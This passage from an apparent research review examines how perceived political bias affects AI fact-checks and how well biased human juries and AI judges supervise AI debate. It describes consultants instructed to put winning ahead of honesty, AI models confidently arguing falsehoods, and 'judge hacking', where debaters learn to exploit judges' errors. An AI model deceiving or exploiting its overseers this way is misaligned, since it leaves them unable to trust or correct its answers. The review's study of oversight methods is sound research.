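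It is uncertain why the two studies disagree. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on questions of health, and that the public had become more sceptical of chatbots by the time they collected their data. The difference in participants may also explain it. Unlike journalism students, people who reject a vaccine have often already decided that official sources are not impartial, and an AI made by a large company may look to them like one more official source.

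The content of a correction still matters in both studies, because even the less trusted messenger changed people's minds. Content also explains some early failures of AI fact-checking. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), fact-checks written by people helped readers tell true headlines from false ones. AI fact-checks lowered belief in true headlines that they wrongly labelled false, and raised belief in false headlines when they gave an uncertain verdict. The ChatGPT model correctly labelled only about 15 percent of true headlines as true, so its fact-checks would probably have done harm whoever readers thought had written them.

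### Telling people that ChatGPT is against them

An AI can also lose its reputation for neutrality when someone attacks it. President Trump has often called AI "woke" and has signed an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government, while some left-wing organisers have started a movement called QuitGPT. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effects of such attacks in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Between December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) about an economic claim they believed but most academic economists reject. For example, some believed that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves, or that each job an immigrant takes means one less for a citizen.

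The researchers randomly chose what people read before the conversation. One group read nothing. Another read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The last group read a similar warning that included true information about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned that he had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden and saw a picture of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a picture of him with Trump.

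| What people read first | Fall in agreement with the false claim (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | |
| ChatGPT's data favour the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with Altman's politics | 0.86 | 28% |

The margin of error on the 28 percent loss runs from 16 to 40 percent. Among people who had strongly believed the claim, 34 percent gave it up completely if they had read nothing, but only 22 percent did if they had read about Altman. The general warning caused a significantly smaller loss than either partisan warning, so the idea that ChatGPT was on the wrong side mattered more than the idea that it could be wrong.

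People who had just read that ChatGPT was biased against their party still changed their minds nearly three-quarters as much as everyone else. This fits Lee and colleagues' result with the red and blue fact-checkers, and the larger sample allows a better estimate of how much perceived bias reduces persuasion.

It is harder to say whether people were being reasonable. As explained earlier, a source's bias should matter less when its answer hurts its own side. A Republican who believes in rent control, and who has just read that ChatGPT leans left, should find it more convincing when it argues against rent control. Yet DiGiuseppe and Robison report that the warnings still reduced persuasion when they took into account whether a claim suited the person's party. This suggests that people discounted the AI because they associated it with the other side, without considering which way its bias would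 push the answer. However, the comparison relies on smaller groups within the sample, and people could also have taken the warning to mean that ChatGPT was badly made.

The transcripts are consistent with this. People who read about Altman wrote more and argued more rather than losing interest, which DiGiuseppe and Robison see as a sign of motivated reasoning. Arguing may have made the warning more effective, since Little and Nunnari found that people who know they must argue for a side learn less from what they read. But a person with honest doubts about a source would also ask it harder questions.

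People who read the warnings also trusted AI slightly less in general and were less willing to let it challenge their opinions again. If they stop having such conversations, they lose all the benefit of future ones, not just a quarter of it. Each participant had only one conversation, so the experiment could not measure how many would stop.

Stronger attacks might also reduce a correction's effect further. DiGiuseppe and Robison compare their result with an experiment on the Affordable Care Act, in which information had half its usual effect when participants first thought about their party loyalty and then received the information in an uncivil form. Economic claims such as the one about rent control are seldom a test of loyalty, so the 28 percent figure may not hold for beliefs that a group expects its members to share.

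### An AI that cites one side's sources

Chatbots usually name their sources, so an AI's choice of sources can make it seem to take a side. Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, showed 682 Americans a piece of partisan misinformation and then an AI's verdict on it, which cited sources from the participant's own side, the other side or a third party. When the misinformation favored the participant's own side, citing sources from that side made the correction more effective. An AI can therefore point out that people on one's own side have already rejected a claim, which politicians are seldom willing to do.

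He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1. One searched only left-leaning news outlets and took a left-leaning point of view, and the other searched only right-leaning outlets and took a right-leaning one. Both also cited fact-checking sites such as Snopes where they could. In the first of two experiments, 412 people rated their trust in eight political headlines, then questioned one chatbot about four of them and the other chatbot about the rest. Participants saw examples of the outlets each chatbot used, and most worked out its politics correctly.

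The chatbot's politics made little difference. When a chatbot correctly called a headline true, trust in the headline rose by 0.93 points on a five-point scale, and when it correctly called one false, trust fell by 0.78. A chatbot with opposing politics was less convincing only when it vouched for a true headline that was far from the user's politics. For example, a left-leaning chatbot would be less likely to convince a conservative that good news about Democrats was true. This difference didn't appear for false headlines, perhaps because people doubt political news more readily than they believe it.

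In the second experiment, 293 people chose their own chatbot. Most liberals (89 percent) and moderates (75 percent) picked the left-leaning one, while most conservatives (64 percent) picked the right-leaning one. The choice did little harm because both chatbots gave the correct verdict at least 80 percent of the time. But wrong verdicts also changed people's minds. In both experiments, people's trust in a true headline fell by about one point when a chatbot called it false. If one side's chatbot were much less accurate than the other's, the people who trusted it enough to choose it would come away believing more falsehoods.

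### Grok and Perplexity on X

On X, people already choose between AI fact-checkers. Users can reply to a post by tagging xAI's Grok or Perplexity, and the chatbot answers in public. Indicator's *Grok is this true?* reports that the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the platform was a question about whether a post was true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to the two chatbots between February and September 2025, about 7.6 percent of everything people asked them. *Fact-check?* (2026) gives a later count of 1.56 million.

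People who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true of Perplexity. This is not surprising, since xAI's owner, Elon Musk, has campaigned against what he calls left-wing bias in AI and has promoted Grok as an alternative. Among the participants in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment who read no warning, Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Most participants who read no warning had no strong opinion either way, which may be why a few sentences about Altman could make such a difference.

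Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. The AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, Democrats and Republicans responded differently. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. This is the clearest evidence that the public can see a particular AI as partisan while seeing others as fairly neutral.

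The partisan reputation matters more because the two chatbots often disagree. They gave the same rating to only 53 percent of the posts both checked, and for 14 percent, one said true and the other false. Someone who dislikes one chatbot's answer therefore has a fair chance of getting one they prefer from the other. On 100 posts that human fact-checkers also rated, Grok agreed with them 55 percent of the time and Perplexity 58 percent, while the human fact-checkers agreed with each other 64 percent of the time. Later figures in *Fact-check?*, from 188 posts, are 58 percent for Grok-3 and 59 percent among the humans. Many of these posts are evidently hard to classify, so a user who doubts a verdict on X may have good reason.

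Republicans' trust in Grok could also make them more willing to accept corrections of their own party's claims. Users of both parties ask more often about posts by Republicans, and both chatbots are more likely to rate those posts as inaccurate. Republicans who trust Grok therefore often see it contradict someone on their own side. In the HPV study, people listened most to that kind of messenger. But enough unwelcome answers might persuade Republicans that Grok had changed sides.

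These corrections differ from those in most experiments because they happen in public, and because the person who asks is often not the person who is wrong. A user who doubts a post tags Grok underneath it, and according to *Fact-check?*, some do this to mock the author. Grok then corrects the author in front of other people, at an opponent's request. A private conversation spares people that embarrassment. However, *Asking Grok* (2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges with the chatbot and found that its answers often reach only small audiences and seldom concern the posts that receive Community Notes, the corrections that X's users write and rate themselves. Nobody has yet measured whether the people corrected this way change their minds.

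### When the messenger makes a difference

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a correction contains both evidence that people can check themselves and the messenger's word. Suppose again that the gun-control supporter starts out 80 percent sure of the 40 percent figure (odds of 4 to 1). The arguments she can check divide her odds by 4. The AI's word alone would divide them by 1.5 if she thinks the AI is neutral, but would not change them if she thinks it would call the figure false even if it were true.

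| | She thinks the AI is neutral | She thinks the AI would say it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 80% → 73% | 80% → 80% |
| Verdict with evidence she can check | 80% → 40% | 80% → 50% |

If she thinks the AI is biased, a bare verdict has no effect, but the conversation still produces a fall of 30 points instead of 40. That reduction of a quarter is close to the 28 percent that DiGiuseppe and Robison measured. On this account, the label should matter most for short verdicts like Grok's on X, and least for long conversations full of facts.

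Who delivers the correction should also matter only when people trust one messenger more than the other. Boissin and colleagues' participants probably trusted an AI and an unnamed expert about equally, so the label made no difference. People who rejected the COVID-19 vaccine seem to have trusted a student more than an AI, and the label made a large difference. The Republicans in Hegemann's experiment seem to have trusted an AI more than professional fact-checkers. AI can seem neutral compared with a source people already distrust, but biased compared with an ordinary person.

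The red and blue fact-checkers fit this account less well. Their warnings were short, and people knew the fact-checkers were biased, but the warnings still worked. Perhaps participants thought that even a biased fact-checker would seldom call a true headline false. The account also assumes that people are fair-minded, but the rent control example suggests that they sometimes are not.

Much of what a chatbot presents as evidence is also hard to check, including the 2015 survey's findings. If the gun-control supporter thinks the AI is on the other side, she may suspect that it has left out a better survey. She would then discount its evidence as well as its verdict, and a conversation about guns could lose more than a quarter of its effect.

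Debate removes part of this problem. Since the same model argues both sides, a judge who thinks it leans left cannot reject one answer just because of who made the AI. The judge may still suspect that the model argues better for the left-leaning side. The choice of sources would also matter. Zhu and colleagues' result suggests that when the judge supports gun control, an honest debater should quote a gun-control organisation that has dropped the 40 percent figure, if there is one. A dishonest debater would also look for sources on the judge's side, and would probably find more, since many gun-control supporters have repeated the figure.

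## How people with strong prior beliefs judge AI debates

The first experiment in which debate helped people with a realistic task used judges who had almost no opinion at the start. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which judges answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers and could show the judge short quotations from it. In 91 percent of the debates, the judge initially gave each answer a 45 to 55 percent chance of being right. Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies. These debaters were people, mostly members of New York University's debate team. When GPT-4 argued instead, debate worked no better than consultancy.

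Judges have no stake in the plot of a story they haven't read, so these results are weak evidence of how someone like the gun-control supporter would judge a debate. Rahman and colleagues therefore recruited judges who already held opposing views about COVID-19.

### Sceptical and mainstream judges

The researchers surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

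The judges had to decide whether specific claims were true, and the researchers knew the answers from journal articles. Some of the 121 claims concern familiar disputes, such as whether hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients with COVID-19, or whether homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones. Others have no obvious political side, such as the claims that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus and that the ability to fly let bats evolve protection against viruses.

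The AI systems could cite both accurate and misleading web pages that the researchers had collected, but the judges could not look at the sources themselves. The researchers instructed the consultant to put winning ahead of "absolute honesty". The judges completed 448 consultancies and 448 debates, which took about 11 minutes each.

| Judges | Right before and after a debate | Right before and after a consultancy | Debate's final advantage |
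|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Sceptics gained as much from debate as mainstream judges did, about 7 points, which suggests they did not simply dismiss what the AIs told them. Debate's advantage over consultancy (last column) was much smaller for sceptics, at 4.7 points, and could be due to chance. The advantage was larger for mainstream judges mainly because consultancy, which uses a single AI, made them less accurate. However, the researchers could not rule out statistically that debate's advantage is the same for both groups.

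The researchers also did not randomly assign people to debate or consultancy, which weakens the comparison further. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. They began the debates only slightly more accurate than the judges had been in the consultancies, so they don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19. But they had already seen an AI argue confidently for falsehoods, and some of debate's 10-point advantage may come from that.

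### When a single AI contradicted the judge

In about half of the consultancies, the AI argued against what the judge believed. The AI was right in some of these sessions and wrong in others, so they allow a direct comparison of resistance to correct arguments with over-deference to incorrect ones.

| Situation | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge wrong, AI right: judge ended right | 31 of 40 (78%) | 31 of 43 (72%) | 62 of 83 (75%) |
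| Judge right, AI wrong: judge ended wrong | 46 of 76 (61%) | 25 of 64 (39%) | 71 of 140 (51%) |

In total, judges corrected 62 wrong answers and abandoned 71 right ones after the AI disagreed with them, so accuracy fell in these sessions. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement "frequently triggers resistance" in consultancy, but their figures suggest that too little resistance was the larger problem.

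Some judges changed their answers even when the consultant agreed with them. Nineteen percent of those who started out wrong ended up right, and 10 percent of those who started out right ended up wrong. When a correct consultant disagreed with mistaken judges, the share who changed their answers was 56 percentage points higher. When a wrong consultant disagreed with correct judges, it was 40 points higher. True arguments were more persuasive than false ones, but false ones were still very effective.

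Sceptics were nearly as easy to correct as mainstream judges and considerably harder to mislead. People who reject vaccines may be harder to mislead because they are used to doubting confident summaries of the evidence, but that habit should also have made them reject more of the true corrections. Each group had 34 people, most of whom judged several claims, so a few unusually stubborn or trusting people could have produced much of the difference.

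### Debate protected right answers

The published percentages can be turned back into counts to show what happened to judges who started wrong and to judges who started right.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Started wrong, ended right | 74 of 165 (45%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Started right, ended wrong | 43 of 283 (15%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

Debate corrected no more errors than consultancy did, even though the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate did better only because more of the judges who started with the right answer kept it. When a consultant argued unopposed for the wrong answer, 51 percent of these judges gave up the right one, compared with 15 percent in debates, where the honest side could reply.

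Facing an opponent also makes true arguments less persuasive. A consultant arguing alone for the correct answer changed a mistaken judge's answer 75 percent of the time, but an honest debater did so 45 percent of the time. In a debate, a capable AI always argues for the mistaken judge's answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied teams of people answering questions with the help of several AI systems, suggests that this kind of support can make people much less likely to accept a correction. Teams that had the wrong answer failed to take up correct advice 3.9 percent of the time overall, but 64.5 percent of the time when one of the AI systems agreed with them.

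Judges who began confident in a wrong answer were the hardest to correct. Of those who rated their confidence at 70 or more out of 100, a third ended up right after a debate and 42 percent after a consultancy, though that difference could be due to chance. Among judges who began wrong with a confidence below 40, the shares were 62 percent after a debate and 54 percent after a consultancy. If all of a developer's judges began confidently wrong about a question, the honest debater would lose about two debates in three, and training would reward the false answer.

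Debate improved the match between judges' confidence and their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and what turned out to be true. Lower is better, and someone who always answers "50 percent" scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy, in which judges talked to a single AI, worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so they would have scored better by always answering "50 percent."

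### Whether the claims touched anyone's identity

The two groups of judges began with almost the same accuracy in the debates, 62 and 64 percent. The differences are usually far larger on questions that divide people by group. In Kahan's survey, liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans with average science scores were about 60 points apart on whether people are the main cause of global warming. Many of the COVID-19 claims probably had little to do with anyone's identity. For example, someone who rejects vaccines, as does everyone else in their church, can still have no feelings about the antibodies of men and women.

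The two groups could also have equal averages even if both are biased. Suppose half of the claims have a true answer that sceptics welcome, and the other half have one that mainstream judges welcome. If each group were right 80 percent of the time when it liked the truth and 45 percent when it didn't, both would average 62.5 percent. On the claim about cloth masks, for example, someone who defended masks throughout the pandemic might not want to hear that a homemade one works less well.

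To test the effect of identity, researchers would therefore sort the claims by which group would welcome the truth, as Kahan did with the two versions of the gun-ban table. Rahman and colleagues report results only by the judge's general outlook. They have released their data, so others could try this sorting, though 121 claims and 68 judges might be too few for a clear answer.

The researchers also selected sceptics by their beliefs, not their group memberships. Some sceptics may have formed their views alone after a bad experience with a doctor, so they would have strong prior beliefs but wouldn't risk losing friends by changing them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about confirmation bias than about identity-protective cognition.

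### Mistaken beliefs about technology

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) avoided one of the problems in the COVID-19 study by having each person judge only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could carry over lessons from an earlier session. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued about ten scientific and technological developments, such as exoplanets, quantum computers and images of black holes.

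Each judge first said which of two general statements was correct, for example that people have built supersonic aircraft or that they have not. The judge then chose between two narrower statements, one fitting each view. The true one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and lost interest after concluding that such flights were not viable. In the debate, the honest side could point out that Concorde had started carrying passengers in 1976. After the debate, the judge chose again.

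| Judge's general belief | Judges | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Mistaken | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |

The overall gain of 16 points is statistically reliable, but neither group's gain is reliable alone. Judges with a mistaken general belief gained more, mainly because more of them started with the wrong specific answer. Of the 36 who did, 13 (36 percent) changed to the right one, compared with 6 of the 18 (33 percent) who started wrong but held a correct general belief. In this small sample, a mistaken general belief did not make a specific error noticeably harder to correct.

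Consultancy did not help its 80 judges, whose accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73. Judges changed their minds in the same pattern as in the COVID-19 study. They corrected 19 of 54 initial errors (35 percent) after a debate and 16 of 39 (41 percent) after a consultancy. But only 4 of 38 judges gave up a right answer after a debate, compared with 18 of 41 after a consultancy. In both experiments, which used different AI models, subjects and designs, the main benefit of debate was keeping people from being talked out of right answers.

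The size of debate's benefit is less certain. Judges in the debate condition started below 50 percent, the score expected from guessing, so some of them might have improved just by answering a second time. They finished 9 points above the consultancy judges, but with so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance. Even after a debate in which one side could cite Concorde, judges were right not much more often than if they had guessed.

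Another 89 people watched a debate on one question and then answered a second question about the same technology. After the debate about American policy, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. If the debate had changed the judge's general belief, the second answer should also improve. Accuracy was 50.6 percent on the first question and 58.4 percent on the second. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit appeared to transfer, but the margin of error on the second figure runs from 49 to 67 percent, so these judges may have been guessing. Whether the benefit transfers matters for contested subjects, because a gun-control supporter might accept one survey about background checks and then reject the next.

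Confidence was a fairly good guide to accuracy after a debate. In a larger sample that included people who went on to discuss the question in groups, 61 percent of all judges were right, compared with 74 percent of those whose confidence was at least 75. A developer could therefore make the verdicts more accurate by discarding those given with low confidence. This would be risky for a question about guns, however, because the judges most loyal to a group might also be the most confident.

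Carro and colleagues deliberately chose questions with clear answers on which people's beliefs were weak, such as whether astronomers have photographed a black hole. No party or church expects its members to deny that they have. Carro and colleagues argue that politically divisive topics often have no objective answer. That is true of many policy disputes, but some factual questions with good answers do divide the parties. Nyhan and colleagues took one such question from the FBI's crime figures, and another is what share of guns are sold without a background check.

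### When judges know that the AI is usually right

In both experiments, the researchers had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. An AI in ordinary use is right more than half the time on most subjects, so it makes more sense to defer to it than to the consultant.

The COVID-19 results give a rough idea of how much this changes the comparison. Judges ended up right in 84 percent of the sessions where the consultant was right and 37 percent of those where it was wrong, counting both agreement and disagreement. If judges responded in the same way to a consultant that was right 75 percent of the time, their accuracy would be

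0.75 × 84 + 0.25 × 37 ≈ 72 percent

That is slightly better than the 70 percent they achieved with debate, but worse than the 75 percent they would get by accepting everything the AI told them. The consultant would need to be right only about 70 percent of the time to match debate.

Recchia and colleagues tested almost exactly this situation, and their participants' 71 percent is close to the estimate. Half of those participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it, which resembles a one-round debate. Reading both arguments made them defer less to the model. The odds they gave to its original answer rose about threefold, compared with fivefold for the other half. Their final accuracy was 73 percent against 69 percent, a difference that could be chance, but they did better on the questions that the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that last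 comparison, but it fits the other two experiments, in which hearing both sides protected people from an AI's mistakes.

Such protection may be worth having even if average accuracy stays the same, because developers need judges to catch the AI's wrong answers.

The participants found some of those errors by careful questioning. In 72 conversations, they reached the right answer although the model's original answer had been wrong. In 40 of these, they caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. In another 20, the model argued for the right answer this time. A more capable model would contradict itself less, so this kind of questioning may stop working.

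In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers much more time. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, read GPT-4's answer to each, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The list did not help, and the two groups were right 73 and 74 percent of the time. Ten people who researched the questions without AI also averaged 73 percent.

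Doing research made the participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, and this still happened when the researchers paid them $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any part of the argument. Suppose an AI cites a 1994 survey to argue that 40 percent of guns change hands without a background check. A judge who confirms that the survey exists may trust the answer more, without asking whether such an old survey describes sales today.

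These participants already believed that the AI was probably right, and they interpreted the evidence to fit that belief. Recchia and colleagues warn that the same could happen in a debate if judges can guess which answer the model would give when asked directly. On a political question, a judge who thinks that chatbots lean left might make this guess before the debate starts.

Style can also sway judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that presentation style shifted verdicts by 8.6 points among 369 judges of debates about detective stories.

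### Resistance compared with over-deference

Other research on AI advice does not always find that people err more often by deferring too much. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode an AI's advice in 30.5 percent of trials, and about two-thirds of that advice was correct, so they seem to have resisted it too much.

But the AI was right far more often than it was wrong, so people had many more chances to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The reported figures imply that about three-quarters of the advice was correct, and that people rejected roughly 28 percent of the correct advice and accepted roughly 60 percent of the wrong advice. Rejecting correct advice caused more errors in total, even though people were more likely to err when the advice was wrong. If an AI were nearly always right, most errors would come from rejecting its advice, even if the judges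 were very bad at spotting its mistakes.

The teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* are a better counterexample, because the researchers measured each error against the number of chances to make it. The teams missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and it misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where they started out right. Both rates are far lower than those in the COVID-19 study. But when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a right one more than 10 percent of the time.

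People can also defer to an AI when they could decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, people with access to the advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have abandoned answers they already knew. Rewarding accuracy made people override the AI more often, so paying judges for correct verdicts may reduce over-deference, at least on questions whose answers the developer can check.

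The balance between the two errors changes when a second AI argues back, and most of the remaining errors are ones the judges started with. This was true of 91 of the 134 wrong verdicts after the COVID-19 debates and 35 of the 39 after the technology debates. Some of those judges may have heard a poor case for the truth or faced a claim that was hard to assess, so stubbornness may not explain all of these errors. If a debate about guns went the same way, it would usually prevent an AI from talking the gun-control supporter out of a true belief, but it would be less likely to change her mind about the 40 percent figure.

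## Whether panels, AI judges and changed rules reduce the judge's bias

Most of the wrong verdicts after debates came from judges who had started out wrong. A remedy for bias therefore has to change more of those verdicts or stop them from deciding the result. Researchers have suggested using several judges, AI judges, and different rules about who judges which questions.

### Why a jury can do better or worse than one judge

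The mathematical case for several judges dates from the late eighteenth century, when the French mathematician Condorcet worked out his jury theorem. It covers a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, where each member has the same chance p of being right and the members make their mistakes independently. With seven judges, at least four have to be right, which happens with probability

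35p⁴(1 − p)³ + 21p⁵(1 − p)² + 7p⁶(1 − p) + p⁷

The 35 is the number of ways to pick which four of the seven judges are right, and the other terms cover five, six and seven being right. If each judge is right 65 percent of the time, the majority is right about 80 percent of the time with seven judges and 92 percent with 21.

But if each judge is right only 35 percent of the time, a panel of seven that decides by majority vote is right about 20 percent of the time, and a panel of 21 about 8 percent. In the earlier invented example of a debate about the 40 percent figure, gun-control supporters picked the honest debater 35 percent of the time and gun-rights supporters 75 percent. A jury made up only of gun-control supporters would therefore get this question wrong more often than a single member would.

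| Gun-rights supporters | Gun-control supporters | Average judge is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 75% | 93% |
| 4 | 3 | 58% | 68% |
| 3 | 4 | 52% | 55% |
| 0 | 7 | 35% | 20% |

These figures assume that two judges on the same side err independently of each other. In practice they may read the same newspapers and fall for the same argument. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how much this matters. If K judges each err with probability ε, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the variance of the panel's error rate is

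ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

When ρ is 0, the variance keeps shrinking as the panel grows. When ρ is 0.3, seven judges are only as useful as 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.3) = 2.5 independent ones, and when ρ is 1, they are no more useful than one. If all the judges lean the same way, a larger panel measures that lean more precisely but does not reduce it.

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata proposed diverse juries for AI debate to counter judge hacking, in which debaters learn to win by exploiting judges' mistakes. An argument that appeals to one group's loyalty should fail with judges who don't share that loyalty, so a mixed jury gives a dishonest debater fewer mistakes to exploit. Voudouris, Witte and Akata also predict that adding judges who share a bias will not help, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate,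 but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

There is some evidence that political bias need not ruin a group's judgement. In *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (2019), Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola found that social influence made people's answers more accurate and reduced polarisation. Much of the research on crowds, however, asks for numerical estimates, which people can adjust gradually, while a judge who has to choose between two debaters can't move part of the way. For example, someone who thinks that 40 percent of guns change hands without a check can move to 30 after seeing other people's answers, which improves the group's average.

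### Three people who saw the same debate

Carro and colleagues tested panels using the debates about supersonic aircraft, black holes and other technologies. After the experiments, they sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, then calculated each group's vote in their analysis. Under weighted voting, each person's vote counted in proportion to how confident they were after the debate.

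| Most of the panel began with | Panels | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct general belief | 36 | 72.2% | 86.1% |
| A mistaken general belief | 36 | 19.4% | 44.4% |
| All panels | 72 | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The overall gain is statistically reliable and is the largest that Carro and colleagues found with human judges, but most of it comes from the debate. The people on these panels gained 13 points as individuals, and much of the rest comes from the arithmetic of majority voting, which Condorcet described. In the three experiments that supplied the panels, individuals were right about 48 percent of the time before the debate and 59 percent after it. Majority voting tends to push accuracy further down when it is below 50 percent and further up when it is above, so the same improvement looks bigger. Compared with a single judge who has read the debate,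 a panel of three was right about 7 points more often with weighted voting and 4 points more often with simple voting. With only 72 panels, either difference could be due to chance.

The second row of the table, which covers panels whose majority began with a mistaken belief, matters most for group identity. These panels improved a great deal but were still wrong more often than right. If a developer had trained an AI on their verdicts, the training would have favored false answers.

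Weighting votes by confidence got two more panels right than simple voting did, but it could do harm on a subject like guns. Suppose a loyal gun-control supporter votes for the 40 percent figure with a confidence of 90, and two less committed judges vote against it with confidences of 40 and 45. The loyal judge wins by 90 to 85, although simple voting would have given the right answer.

Discussion didn't help. In another experiment, 127 people read a debate, gave a verdict, and then talked it over in small groups for three to ten minutes while a coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute. Eighty were right before the discussion and 79 after. Another 105 people each talked with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, and the number who were right rose from 57 to 60, which could easily be chance.

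None of these people had a group to please. If a gun-control supporter had to explain to other supporters why she had ruled against their side's figure, discussion might increase her bias. With a secret vote, she would at least not have to explain her ruling to them.

### AI judges with borrowed opinions

An AI judge can't lose friends over a verdict and can decide thousands of debates cheaply. But in an early study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges did better than AI judges under every method tested. The questions were about science fiction stories that the judges couldn't see.

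Rahman and colleagues got a better result with claims about COVID-19. They gave GPT-4o personas that matched their human judges' age, education, politics and beliefs about the pandemic, then had it judge debates. In one version, the debaters also had access to the judge's persona and could adapt their arguments to it.

| Judge | Right after a debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
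| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters didn't know | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters knew | 78.5% |

Surprisingly, GPT-4o became more accurate when half of its personas were sceptics. Perhaps the personas didn't give it the biases of the people they described. When it judged the same debates as those people, it agreed with them 66.1 percent of the time with a persona and 67.9 percent without one. Two judges who are right 78 and 70 percent of the time would agree about 61 percent of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. GPT-4o with a persona therefore seems to have repeated few of its human counterpart's mistakes.

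That may be good news for a developer who only wants accurate verdicts. But it is weak evidence that debate can overcome loyalty, because GPT-4o may have had no loyalty to overcome. It had also probably learned a lot about COVID-19 in training, whereas the 2024 judges could not have known the plots of the stories.

Carro and colleagues tried harder to give AI judges false beliefs. They put a general belief in the model's standing instructions, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and then showed the model a debate on a narrower question. The table shows how often judges with a false belief chose the right answer.

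| Model | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash also improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved most, but it was still right only about 20 percent of the time. By comparison, people who began with a mistaken general belief were right 44 percent of the time after a debate.

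When Claude Sonnet 4 had a true belief, its accuracy rose slightly after a debate, from 91.4 to 93.4 percent. Debate thus moved it further towards whatever the researchers had told it to believe, because with two sides to choose from, it could always find an argument for that view. Consultancy moved judges away from the belief they had been given. Accuracy rose from 11 to 21 percent for judges with a false belief and fell from 92 to 75 percent for judges with a true one.

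The instructions could explain this behavior, even though it resembles what a loyal partisan might do. They told the models to answer sincerely from the assigned point of view, and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that changed its answer too readily would have disobeyed the first instruction. All these models are also some way behind the current ones, and they differed so much that a developer would have to test each new judge separately.

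### Panels of AI models

Copies of one model make a poor panel because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had AI models pick the better of two written answers. They polled one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, repeatedly on each pair. Its majority vote was right 46.3 percent of the time with one vote, 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five. The errors of the Qwen3 models had correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.95) = 1.04 independent votes.

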